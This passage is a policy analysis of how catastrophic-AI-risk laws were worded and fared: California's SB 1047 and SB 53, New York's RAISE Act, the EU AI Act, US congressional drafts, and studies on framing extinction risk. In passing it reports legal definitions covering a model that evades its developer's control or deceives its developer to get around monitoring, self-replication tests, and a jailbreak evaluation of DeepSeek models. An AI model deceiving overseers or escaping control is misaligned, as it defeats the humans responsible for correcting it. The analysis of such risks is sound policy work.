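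Supporters of the framework can fairly say that it let companies bring products to market without a long fight in Congress, and that regulators have found no serious harm to health from the engineered crops they approved. It is hard to know how much credit the framework deserves for this safety record, since the crops may have been safe anyway. The framework shows what agencies can do with old laws when the danger turns out to be modest, but a technology with catastrophic risks would be a harder test.

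### When do legislators come back?

Once an agency or court settles on a reading of a law, people who like that reading only have to block new legislation to keep it. Legislators have tended to act quickly when a strict reading hurt an organized group. Congress suspended the saccharin ban within months and exempted pesticide residues from the Delaney clause four years after a court enforced it. EU legislators, under pressure from plant breeders, took eight years to undo the ruling on gene editing. Loose readings have lasted longer. Congress took 25 years to respond to the asbestos ruling, and the sponsors of Dickey-Wicker have waited since 1999. Superfund's strict reading, which saved the government money, is an exception. These are a handful of well-known cases, so the pattern is only suggestive.

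If it holds, supporters of a strict law should worry more about an unfavorable court interpretation than its opponents do. Opponents who lose in court can expect help from legislators, while supporters may have to live with a loss for decades.

The biotechnology cases also show that definitions based on how a product was made become outdated, because a developer can switch techniques and leave the dangerous feature unchanged, as Scotts did with its grass. Osborne Clarke describes the EU's new regulation as a move towards judging plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made. A training-cost threshold for AI models has the same weakness as a method-based definition. A law based on what a model can do avoids this weakness but is harder to enforce, because someone has to test the model to know whether the law applies.

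## How have AI bills been worded, and what became of them?

Legislators copied heavily from one another when they wrote the first laws on catastrophic AI risk, so their changes are easy to see. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed one bill in 2024 and signed its successor exactly a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed a bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to replace most of it. The EU passed a broad law and asked outside experts to draft the details. In 2026 members of Congress were still negotiating.

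The American bills cover a model if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Some add a test based on cost or revenue.

| Text | Emphasis of the title | Definition of the harm | Main duty | Who fills the gaps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Safe and secure innovation | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage, plus "other grave harms" | Take reasonable care, and release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Courts | Newsom vetoed it |
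| California SB 53 (2025) | Transparency | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion of damage | Publish a safety plan and follow it | Mostly developers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, first text (2025) | Responsibility, safety and education | At least 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage | Release no model that poses an unreasonable risk | Courts | Hochul signed it, then legislators replaced it |
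| New York RAISE Act, amended (2026) | Unchanged | Same as SB 53 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Developers and a new state office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | None | "Systemic risk", in broad terms | Assess and reduce systemic risks | The Commission, through a code of practice | Fines possible since August 2026 |
| Great American AI Act (House draft, 2026) | National pride | Same numbers as SB 53 | Publish a safety plan | Mostly developers | Discussion draft |
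| US Senate talks (2026) | None yet | "Catastrophic risks" | Duty of care, with a government power to block models | Undecided | No published text by mid-September |

### California's first attempt

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. An early version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, required a developer to decide before training a model whether it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

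Legislators rewrote this test several times. One round of amendments removed the exemption and added outside audits, according to *SB 1047*, an analysis for members by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In August, after Anthropic and other companies asked for changes, the sponsors replaced a duty to provide "reasonable assurance" against dangerous outcomes with a duty to take "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic then gave the bill cautious support. This is some evidence that softer wording can win over a critic, but some of the concessions Anthropic got at the same time were not about wording.

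The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. Before training one, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm" and keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of such a harm.

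The definition of critical harm mixed numbers with open-ended words. Damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure counted if it reached $500 million, but the bill gave no number for "mass casualties", so a judge would have had to decide whether 20 deaths were enough. A final category covered other grave harms "of comparable severity". This wording was general in the same sense as the vehicles rule, because it would have covered a disaster that nobody had thought to list.

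The bill did not define reasonable care either. It told judges to weigh four things, none of them conclusive: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. The third would have given companies some influence over the standard. If every developer had tested for biological weapons but none had tested whether a model would resist being shut down, a developer that skipped the shutdown test could have argued that its protocol was as good as anyone's. Edelman found something similar among employers, whose own procedures became judges' idea of fairness. The state could have responded by citing the fourth consideration, under which a judge could still have found the whole industry careless.

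State officials could have updated the computing threshold each year and issued guidance that developers would have had to consider. But the attorney general would have had to sue to enforce the duty, and a court would have decided what was reasonable. For violations that caused injury or damage, or imminently threatened public safety, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations.

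Both chambers passed the bill in late August. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### What the governor objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to how the bill chose which models to cover. He argued that cost and computing power were poor guides to danger because a smaller, specialized model might be just as dangerous as a large one. He said that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards even to basic functions.

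In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not mention "reasonable care", "unreasonable risk" or "mass casualties". The closest he came was to insist that consequences for bad actors be "clear and enforceable". He also agreed with Senator Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. Wiener's office replied that Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

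A year later he signed SB 53, which also identifies the models it covers by computing power, with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. If the size threshold had been decisive in 2024, it should have been a problem in 2025 too, though he may have changed his mind after the expert group he had convened on frontier models reported in June 2025.

### A precise harm and an open duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) is named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Its central definition is much more exact than the one in SB 1047. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

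- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes falls in share value, lawful activity by the federal government, and dangers from information available elsewhere in similar form. It also has no catch-all, so a catastrophe outside its three categories would not count.

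The law gives numbers for how bad the harm must be, but not for how likely it must be. If a developer thinks its model has a one in ten thousand chance of helping to cause a pandemic, it is mostly up to the developer to decide whether that risk is "material".

Under the law's main duty, each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it approaches ten subjects, such as setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities, using outside evaluators and securing its models against theft. Legislators did not set any of the capability thresholds. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls this a "very light-touch approach" and explains that developers need only describe whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks.

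A developer must also comply with its own framework, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which gives developers a reason to avoid precise promises. Suppose one developer promises not to release any model that makes novices twice as likely to succeed at a step in making a pathogen, and another promises to "consider appropriate safeguards" if a model seems dangerous. If both release a model that doubles novices' success, only the first has clearly broken its promise. The open wording that was in the text of SB 1047 has therefore moved into the companies' frameworks, and each company chooses how open its own wording is. Rivals, journalists and employees can compare the published frameworks, which puts some pressure on companies to write serious ones, but a cautious lawyer would still advise against precise promises.

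SB 53 is a mild case of indirect framing. Its title and duties are about transparency, but its findings mention "loss of control" along with hacking and biological attacks, so legislators who read the first two pages knew the bill was about these risks. SB 1047 had made taking care a duty, whereas SB 53 only includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", though courts must interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

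The duty to report incidents also changed. SB 1047 gave developers 72 hours to report a theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 counts such a theft as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. Developers then have 15 days to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A theft in March that first led to an injury in October would not count until October. A loss of control over a model also counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Deception by a model can count even if nobody is hurt. The model must have deceived its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

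Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group campaigns for stronger AI rules, but the law supports its point because no official inspects developers. The state's first summaries of incident reports and whistleblower complaints are due from January 2027.

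### New York's rewrite

New York legislators passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The act borrowed from SB 1047 but stated its central rule in one sentence, which barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It set a numerical threshold for every kind of critical harm and left out SB 1047's catch-all for other harms. It defined "deploy" to include a company's own use of a model, except for training and testing, so the ban would have applied to a company that used a dangerous model only in-house to run its research.

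Legislators provided even less guidance on the meaning of "unreasonable risk" than those in California. They listed no factors for judges to consider and authorized no agency to write rules. The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

When Hochul signed the bill, she wrote that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is the clearest case in these histories of an official objecting to a bill's open wording. But she also wanted a weaker law. She reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its text with California's, then compromised with its Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations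 (RAISE Act)* (2026). Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry.

Hochul signed the amendments, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, on March 27, 2026. They replaced the original text with most of California's. They removed the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models, cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and narrowed "deploy" to mean only making a model available to others. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also lists an audit requirement and whistleblower protections among the deletions, but the bill that legislators passed in June had neither.

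If Hochul's main concern had been lack of specificity, the legislature could have had a state office define "unreasonable risk". The amendments did create an office, in the Department of Financial Services, and let it adopt rules as needed to carry out the law, a broad power that California's agencies lack. Cooley notes that the office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could therefore demand more disclosure, but it would struggle to justify a rule against releasing a dangerous model, because the law doesn't require developers to make their models safe.

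New York's version is stricter than California's in several small ways. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires a description of how it "approaches" them. Developers in both states can replace quarterly reports on risks from internal use with another schedule, but in New York the state office must agree to it. New York also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the office within 72 hours. Its findings mention catastrophic risks but leave out California's examples of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The omission should matter little, because the operative text still covers a model that evades its developer's control.

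### Did vaguer wording decide which bills survived?

The texts that survived are mostly the more precise ones, which suggests that open wording is not what got these bills past the governors.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | RAISE, first text (replaced) | RAISE, amended (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of the harm | Partly open | Numbers and a closed list | Numbers and a closed list | Numbers and a closed list |
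| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No | No | No |
| Largest fine for a repeat violation, if the model took $200 million of computing to train | $60 million | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
| Duties of a startup that spends $300 million on training and has no revenue | All | Short public report, incident reports | All | Short public report, incident reports |

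The two rejected texts differ from the two accepted ones in the strength of the duty, the size of the fine, and whether a company with little revenue has to meet every requirement. Neither the definition of harm nor audits can explain the results, because the first RAISE text had a numerical definition and no audit requirement, and Hochul still had it replaced.

The history of SB 53 supports the explanation based on weaker duties. The committee analysis lists amendments that the sponsors made to "address opposition concerns". The amendments dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, excluded contractors from whistleblower protection, and excused developers' false statements made reasonably and in good faith. None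 of these changes made the text more ambiguous. The companies' allies won explicit concessions, which they valued more than a good chance of winning a later court case.

SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047 in that its main duty does not apply to companies with less than $500 million in revenue, however powerful their models are. It is broader in that it sets no minimum training cost, so more developers will have to meet at least its lighter duties as computing becomes cheaper. SB 1047 would not have covered a model that took 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million to train.

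Changes in industry positions explain less. Anthropic backed both California bills, somewhat more firmly the second time. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two industry groups, still opposed SB 53 in September 2025, and the state chamber of commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee's staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest amendments. Newsom therefore signed SB 53 over organized opposition, but the opposition was probably less intense than before, because the bill required little of large developers that the leading ones weren't already doing. The bill's findings describe publishing a safety framework as an existing industry practice.

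Newsom also had a personal stake in signing SB 53. He had promised action in his veto message and then commissioned a report from an expert group, and the bill was meant to carry out that group's recommendations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he described the bill as a blueprint for other states.

Ambiguous wording may still have helped the rejected bills pass their legislatures. Majorities in both voted for a ban on "unreasonable" risk, and some members may have expected a mild interpretation. Nobody can check this, because neither legislature voted on a version that defined the term. The governors were in a stronger position than blocs A and B, since a governor who can credibly threaten a veto can often get the wording she wants. Hochul therefore did not have to rely on a court's interpretation of "unreasonable risk".

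These comparisons cover only two states, and New York copied California, so the two signed laws are little more than one piece of evidence. Still, the comparisons suggest that the open duty worried the bills' opponents more than it reassured them. Companies facing fines of tens of millions of dollars may have expected the attorney general and the courts to choose the strict reading, which is when bloc B votes no.

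SB 53's sponsors promised transparency and got a law that requires it, so the law is better described as modest than as hollowed out. The RAISE Act doesn't meet the test for hollowing out either, because the legislature openly repealed the ban itself.

### Europe's broad term and its code

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on "general-purpose" models, which can do many tasks, if they pose "systemic risk". The act defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that has a significant impact on the EU market, through their reach or through negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "society as a whole". The definition could arguably cover an engineered pandemic, mass unemployment or a flood of false news. The act is more exact about which models might pose such a risk, presuming it for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train.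 That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can change it.

The duties are broad too. Developers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. In November 2023, near the end of the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for such models and proposed codes of conduct instead. The compromise kept binding duties but let companies show compliance by following a code of practice, which independent experts would draft for the Commission. This looks like strategic ambiguity, since both sides could accept the duties before the code was written, but the compromise also settled who would lead the work of specifying them.

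About a thousand companies, researchers, campaigners and officials took part in drafting the code. The experts' first draft, in November 2024, listed large-scale discrimination among the systemic risks. A later draft made it optional to assess several risks to fundamental rights, and some of the European Parliament's negotiators on the act protested that the experts were rewriting what legislators had agreed. The final code, published in July 2025, requires developers to analyze four risks in every case: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other systemic risks themselves.

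So a phrase that legislators left broad came to mean, first of all, the catastrophes that many American bills name. The experts had a basis in the law for including weapons and loss of control, because a recital in the act already mentioned weapons and "issues of control". American financial regulators took the same kind of phrase in the other direction, but each new treasury secretary could rewrite their guidance, while the European experts worked to a deadline on a single text.

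OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign any of it, arguing that it went beyond the act. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the act's duties and show the Commission that it does so by other means. The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to fine developers only in August 2026, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the part of the act that covers high-risk uses such as hiring, but not the systemic risk duties.

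### Proposals in Congress

The White House has pressed Congress to override state AI laws, and an executive order directs federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California and New York laws prime targets. Both laws let a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of state ones, if the state has approved the federal rules as substantially equivalent or stricter.

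In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a structure close to California's. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish frameworks, and they would again choose their own thresholds. Catastrophic risk again means more than 50 people killed or injured or more than $1 billion of damage. Penalties would run up to $1 million a day, so a developer that failed to publish a framework for 30 days could owe $30 million, while California's limit is $1 million for each violation.

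The draft is less clear about preemption. For three years it would displace state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws about the use or deployment of models. Frontier safety laws don't always fit into one category. California's rule on protecting unreleased model weights seems to concern development, and its rule on publishing a report when releasing a model seems to concern deployment. Its framework covers both, as well as what a company does with models internally. A judge would have to decide which provisions are preempted, and a state legislature planning a new law on pre-release testing couldn't be sure whether it would survive.

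According to a document from Trahan's office, the sponsors expected the draft to preempt a California law that makes developers summarize their training data, and part of another on watermarking AI content. They expected the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois to be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal standards. Roll Call points out that the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. A court would apply the draft's text, although "federalized" sounds gentler to people who support those laws.

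This did not win over the critics. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI welcomed the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed preemption. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* judged the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action and reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. As in the biotechnology debates of 1977, the sponsors could agree on a technical standard more easily than on whether to let states go further. The mention of catastrophic risk did not seem to be the obstacle, since even a group that rejected the draft welcomed it.

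Senators have discussed a stronger duty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill with a "duty of care". Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and developers could challenge this in federal court. The bill would also override state laws.

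The negotiators had not published any text by September 14. Cruz described the subject as catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which may leave out loss of control. Klobuchar wanted to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test models. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, a choice that would largely determine what "unsafe" means in practice. A company that tests its own models would supply most of the evidence the government needs to block one.

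The power to block a model depends on two further choices. The first is how much proof the government needs. If it has to show that a catastrophe is likely, it may be unable to act on a danger that most people agree exists, as happened to the EPA with asbestos. If reasonable suspicion is enough, developers will fear arbitrary decisions, as some did with "unreasonable risk". The second choice is whether the block stays in place while the court considers it. If a developer could publish a model's weights in the meantime, others would copy them within hours, and the government could not take the model back even if it won the case.

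## Does it help to leave out the words "safety" and "extinction"?

The sponsors of California's SB 53 put "transparency" in its title but kept loss of control in its findings. Other politicians have dropped words about danger altogether. In 2025 the British and American governments each removed "safety" from the name of the institute that tests AI models for them. Neither government passed a statute to do this, but each institute's record before and after the change can be compared as a rough test of indirect framing.

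### Two institutes lose a word

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded Britain's AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of a summit on the dangers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the Labour technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to focus on threats such as the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or free speech. The institute kept testing new models, and its work on loss of control grew. In April 2025 its researchers published tests of whether models could copy themselves onto other computers. In July it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend.

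The US AI Safety Institute began in a similar way under President Biden, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to new models before release. Later that year it joined the British institute in testing a model from each company on biology, hacking, and software and AI development. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, complaining that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He told the center to study "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to examine foreign models, and to oppose burdensome regulation of American companies abroad.

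The center kept working with OpenAI and Anthropic to find weaknesses in their safeguards. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

Testing for weapons and hacking therefore continued in both countries. Work on loss of control did well in Britain, but loss of control was missing from the examples of risks that Lutnick gave the American center. The names probably explain little of this difference. In Washington, a new president had already revoked Biden's main order on AI, and the new name followed the new policy. In London, the government and most of the staff stayed the same. The British case is better evidence that people can do safety work under another name,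 as long as those in charge still want it done.

Ministers and officials had created both institutes without a statute, so a single announcement was enough to redirect them. If a legislature had listed loss of control among an institute's duties, a minister could still have understaffed that work but could not have removed it from the list.

### "Super Intelligence"

President Trump chose a more alarming term in September 2026, when he ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Under the order, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), agencies "will not acknowledge" the old term, but the order sets no date for the switch and takes its definition from the existing legal definition of AI. The State Department applied the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles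 but not to legal language, according to DiMolfetta and Heckman's *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (2026). Some agencies still said AI in early December, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

Vocabulary doesn't seem to drive policy. If it did, the word "superintelligence" should have made the government more cautious, because AI developers typically use it for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Trump uses it mostly as praise. Giella quotes him as saying, "It's not artificial, it's super," although Trump added that it might sometimes be "too super".

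The order does create a problem for drafters. "Superintelligence" now has two distinct meanings, which makes it ambiguous in the strict sense. Developers use it for machines that outthink everyone, while the order uses it for almost any AI system, including spam filters. If a law banned superintelligence without defining it, a court might have to decide whether the ban covered something that may not exist yet or most modern software. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until the end of November, to draft a legal definition. Until Congress passes one, the existing legal definitions stand.

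### A committee in a defense bill

Congress has passed at least one measure, as part of a defense bill, that people worried about an AI catastrophe could welcome. The annual defense policy act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the defense secretary to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. The committee must plan for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people at most intellectual work). It must forecast how the technology will develop, study what rival countries are doing, and propose how the armed forces should adopt and oversee such systems. Its report to Congress is due by January 31, 2027.

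Legislators from bloc A could vote for this because it makes senior officials think about how to control machines that may be hard to control, and legislators from bloc B could do so because it might help the armed forces get those machines before China does. Whether it counts as indirect framing depends on what its sponsors privately wanted, which we can't tell from the text. The text openly names artificial general intelligence but doesn't mention the disaster that some people expect from it.

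The framing deserves little credit. Congress passes a defense policy act every year, and this one ran to about 3,000 pages, so hardly any member can have decided how to vote because of one committee. The committee also imposes no duty on any developer, so the companies had little reason to oppose it. The episode shows that the subject of very advanced AI doesn't stop members from passing a bill they already want. A bill to regulate developers would be much harder to pass.

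### What moves the public to act

Most research on these words has measured how the public reacts to them. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, wanted to know which AI harms lead people to act. Its proposal on the research-funding site Manifund described a "mobilization gap", in which most people worry about AI and want stronger regulation but few join a campaign. In a preregistered trial from March 2026, the group randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about AI harms and then measured how willing they were to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

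The scores appear to be relative to the strongest harm, so a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were ready to act. The ranking may also change with the news. During the week of heaviest coverage of Grok, a chatbot that people were using to make fake nude images, participants wrote more angry comments about child safety.

Extinction also came last in an American study. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 people, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time, so an average message came up about three times. This method forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale they can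 call everything important.

Jobs ranked first among the themes and children second. Weapons did moderately well, mostly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk ranked last or second-to-last in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues blame people's tendency to avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers outside their own experience. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is a difficult case for this theory because it did affect public opinion. The researchers answer that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and many remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War, whereas nobody remembers an AI takeover. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants people to act on AI risk, so they had no obvious motive to play down extinction.

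Jobs ranked first in the American study but in the middle in the British one, which may reflect differences between the countries or between the methods. The American participants judged which message would move them most, while the British researchers measured people's willingness to act after reading about a harm. People may not be good at predicting their own behavior. Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups suggest this, since participants cared a great deal about jobs but tended to think it was up to them to retrain, and seldom connected the risk to politics.

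The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harms. Participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or the benefits of AI. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. They still worried more about present harms, such as job losses, bias and disinformation, as Neuroscience News' *People Worry More About Today’s AI Harms Than Future Catastrophes* summarizes. A sponsor who mentions extinction therefore probably doesn't lose the attention of people who care about bias. But the experiments measured concern, not support for a particular bill.

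Extinction may persuade people when it is argued at length, even if it makes a poor slogan. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The share who wanted the risk treated as a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, since it had little room to rise. The respondents had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, there was no comparison group, and Soares co-wrote the book.

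### Candor with legislators

Moving the public to act is different from winning a legislator's vote. Members of Congress listen to party leaders, donors and lobbyists as well as voters, and most voters never hear of most bills. Trippenbach and colleagues accept this, and argue that elites and institutions decide the outcome when the public pays little attention. They want campaigners to use everyday concerns to make AI matter more to voters, which they expect to create "policy demand" for measures against larger risks too. Their plan covers the years before a vote, so it doesn't help a sponsor decide what to say to an undecided senator next week.

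ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit developing superintelligence, has tried being blunt with legislators. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by its policy adviser leticiagarcia (2025), describes briefings with more than 70 British parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025, drawn about equally from the House of Commons, the House of Lords and the devolved legislatures. Between 80% and 85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and their small staffs had no time to study it. One in three of those the group met went on to publicly back a campaign that acknowledges a risk of extinction and calls for regulation of the most advanced systems, although people had told the group at the start that no legislator would support such strong wording.

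The adviser started briefings with a 2023 statement, signed by Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. If a campaigner simply tells a legislator that AI might kill everyone, the legislator will ask how, and the campaigner may not seem qualified to answer. Legislators' own backgrounds, such as earlier work on regulation, mattered more than their party.

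This is the best direct evidence that the word "extinction" doesn't frighten all legislators away, but it is limited. Legislators who agreed to a 45-minute meeting were probably more open than those who ignored the emails. ControlAI gave nobody the same briefing with "security" in place of "extinction", so we can't tell which word would have won more support. Voting for a bill that an industry opposes is also much riskier for a politician than signing a statement. By mid-2026 the group had more than a hundred supporters, but the government's promised AI bill had stalled.

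The campaign's statement was also explicit about the danger but left the duty unspecified. ControlAI favors a detailed licensing system, with permits to train models above 10^25 operations and checks on the customers of large computing providers. The statement that legislators supported asked only for targeted regulation, so supporters who would disagree about licensing could all sign it.

Researchers could test the choice of words on legislators more directly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment, shows respondents pairs of proposals and randomly varies whether each aims to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation. If legislative staff compared proposals in the same way, with identical duties but different purposes, their answers would be much more relevant to indirect framing than a poll about slogans.

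### The argument over SB 1047

People who helped with SB 1047 disagree about whether its sponsors should have been blunter. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, advised its drafters to say far more explicitly that AI threatens humanity with extinction and that only strong regulation could prevent it. The drafters did not take the advice, and Newsom vetoed the bill. A friend of Soares who helped write it concluded that the advice had been wrong, that the bill was slightly too controversial, and that a slightly weaker one might have become law.

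Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that politicians never understood what the bill was for. Senator Ted Cruz warned that regulation would put the United States behind China, and J.D. Vance warned that it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary young industry. Soares blames this on the bill's modesty, which he says made listeners suspicious, because people who truly feared that everyone would die would ask companies for more than annual reports.

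Soares understates the bill, which did more than ask for reports. Most California legislators voted for it, so any misunderstanding mattered mainly in the governor's office. Newsom's main objection was to which models the bill covered.

SB 53 later became law with much weaker duties, which supports the drafter on one point. But its passage is weak evidence about the effect of candor, because the sponsors made the duties milder without hiding the danger. California has never voted on the kind of bill Soares wanted, with strong duties and a plain warning of extinction.

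Soares concedes that he and the drafter could each interpret the bill's failure as support for what they already believed. The essay's newer evidence comes from seeking endorsements for the book. Of the seven national security professionals approached, five gave strong praise, one gave qualified praise and one had no time. The drafter was surprised enough to revise their view slightly, but pointed out that frankness working in 2025 doesn't prove it would have worked in 2023. The endorsements also came from people who didn't have to vote. Most elected officials declined to comment, and none of the members of Congress who praised the book privately would do so in public.

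At a dinner with an elected official, Soares urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest suggestion was that future AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that their own worries were much bigger, and that superintelligence might start to wipe out humanity in as little as three years. The guests had the same fear, but their caution had kept them from learning that the official shared it, and no poll would detect this problem. If this happens often, sponsors who choose indirect framing will underestimate how many colleagues would support a bill that openly addresses extinction.

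Soares wants people to name what they think is the real problem, without being rude or claiming certainty. They can still work with a senator who disagrees with them when their interests overlap. By this standard, a narrow bill on biological weapons is fine, but a sponsor who mainly fears superintelligence shouldn't pretend that terrorists are the whole reason for it. A commenter on his essay who also worries about AI advised against talking as though a disputed belief were obvious, because listeners then wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue.

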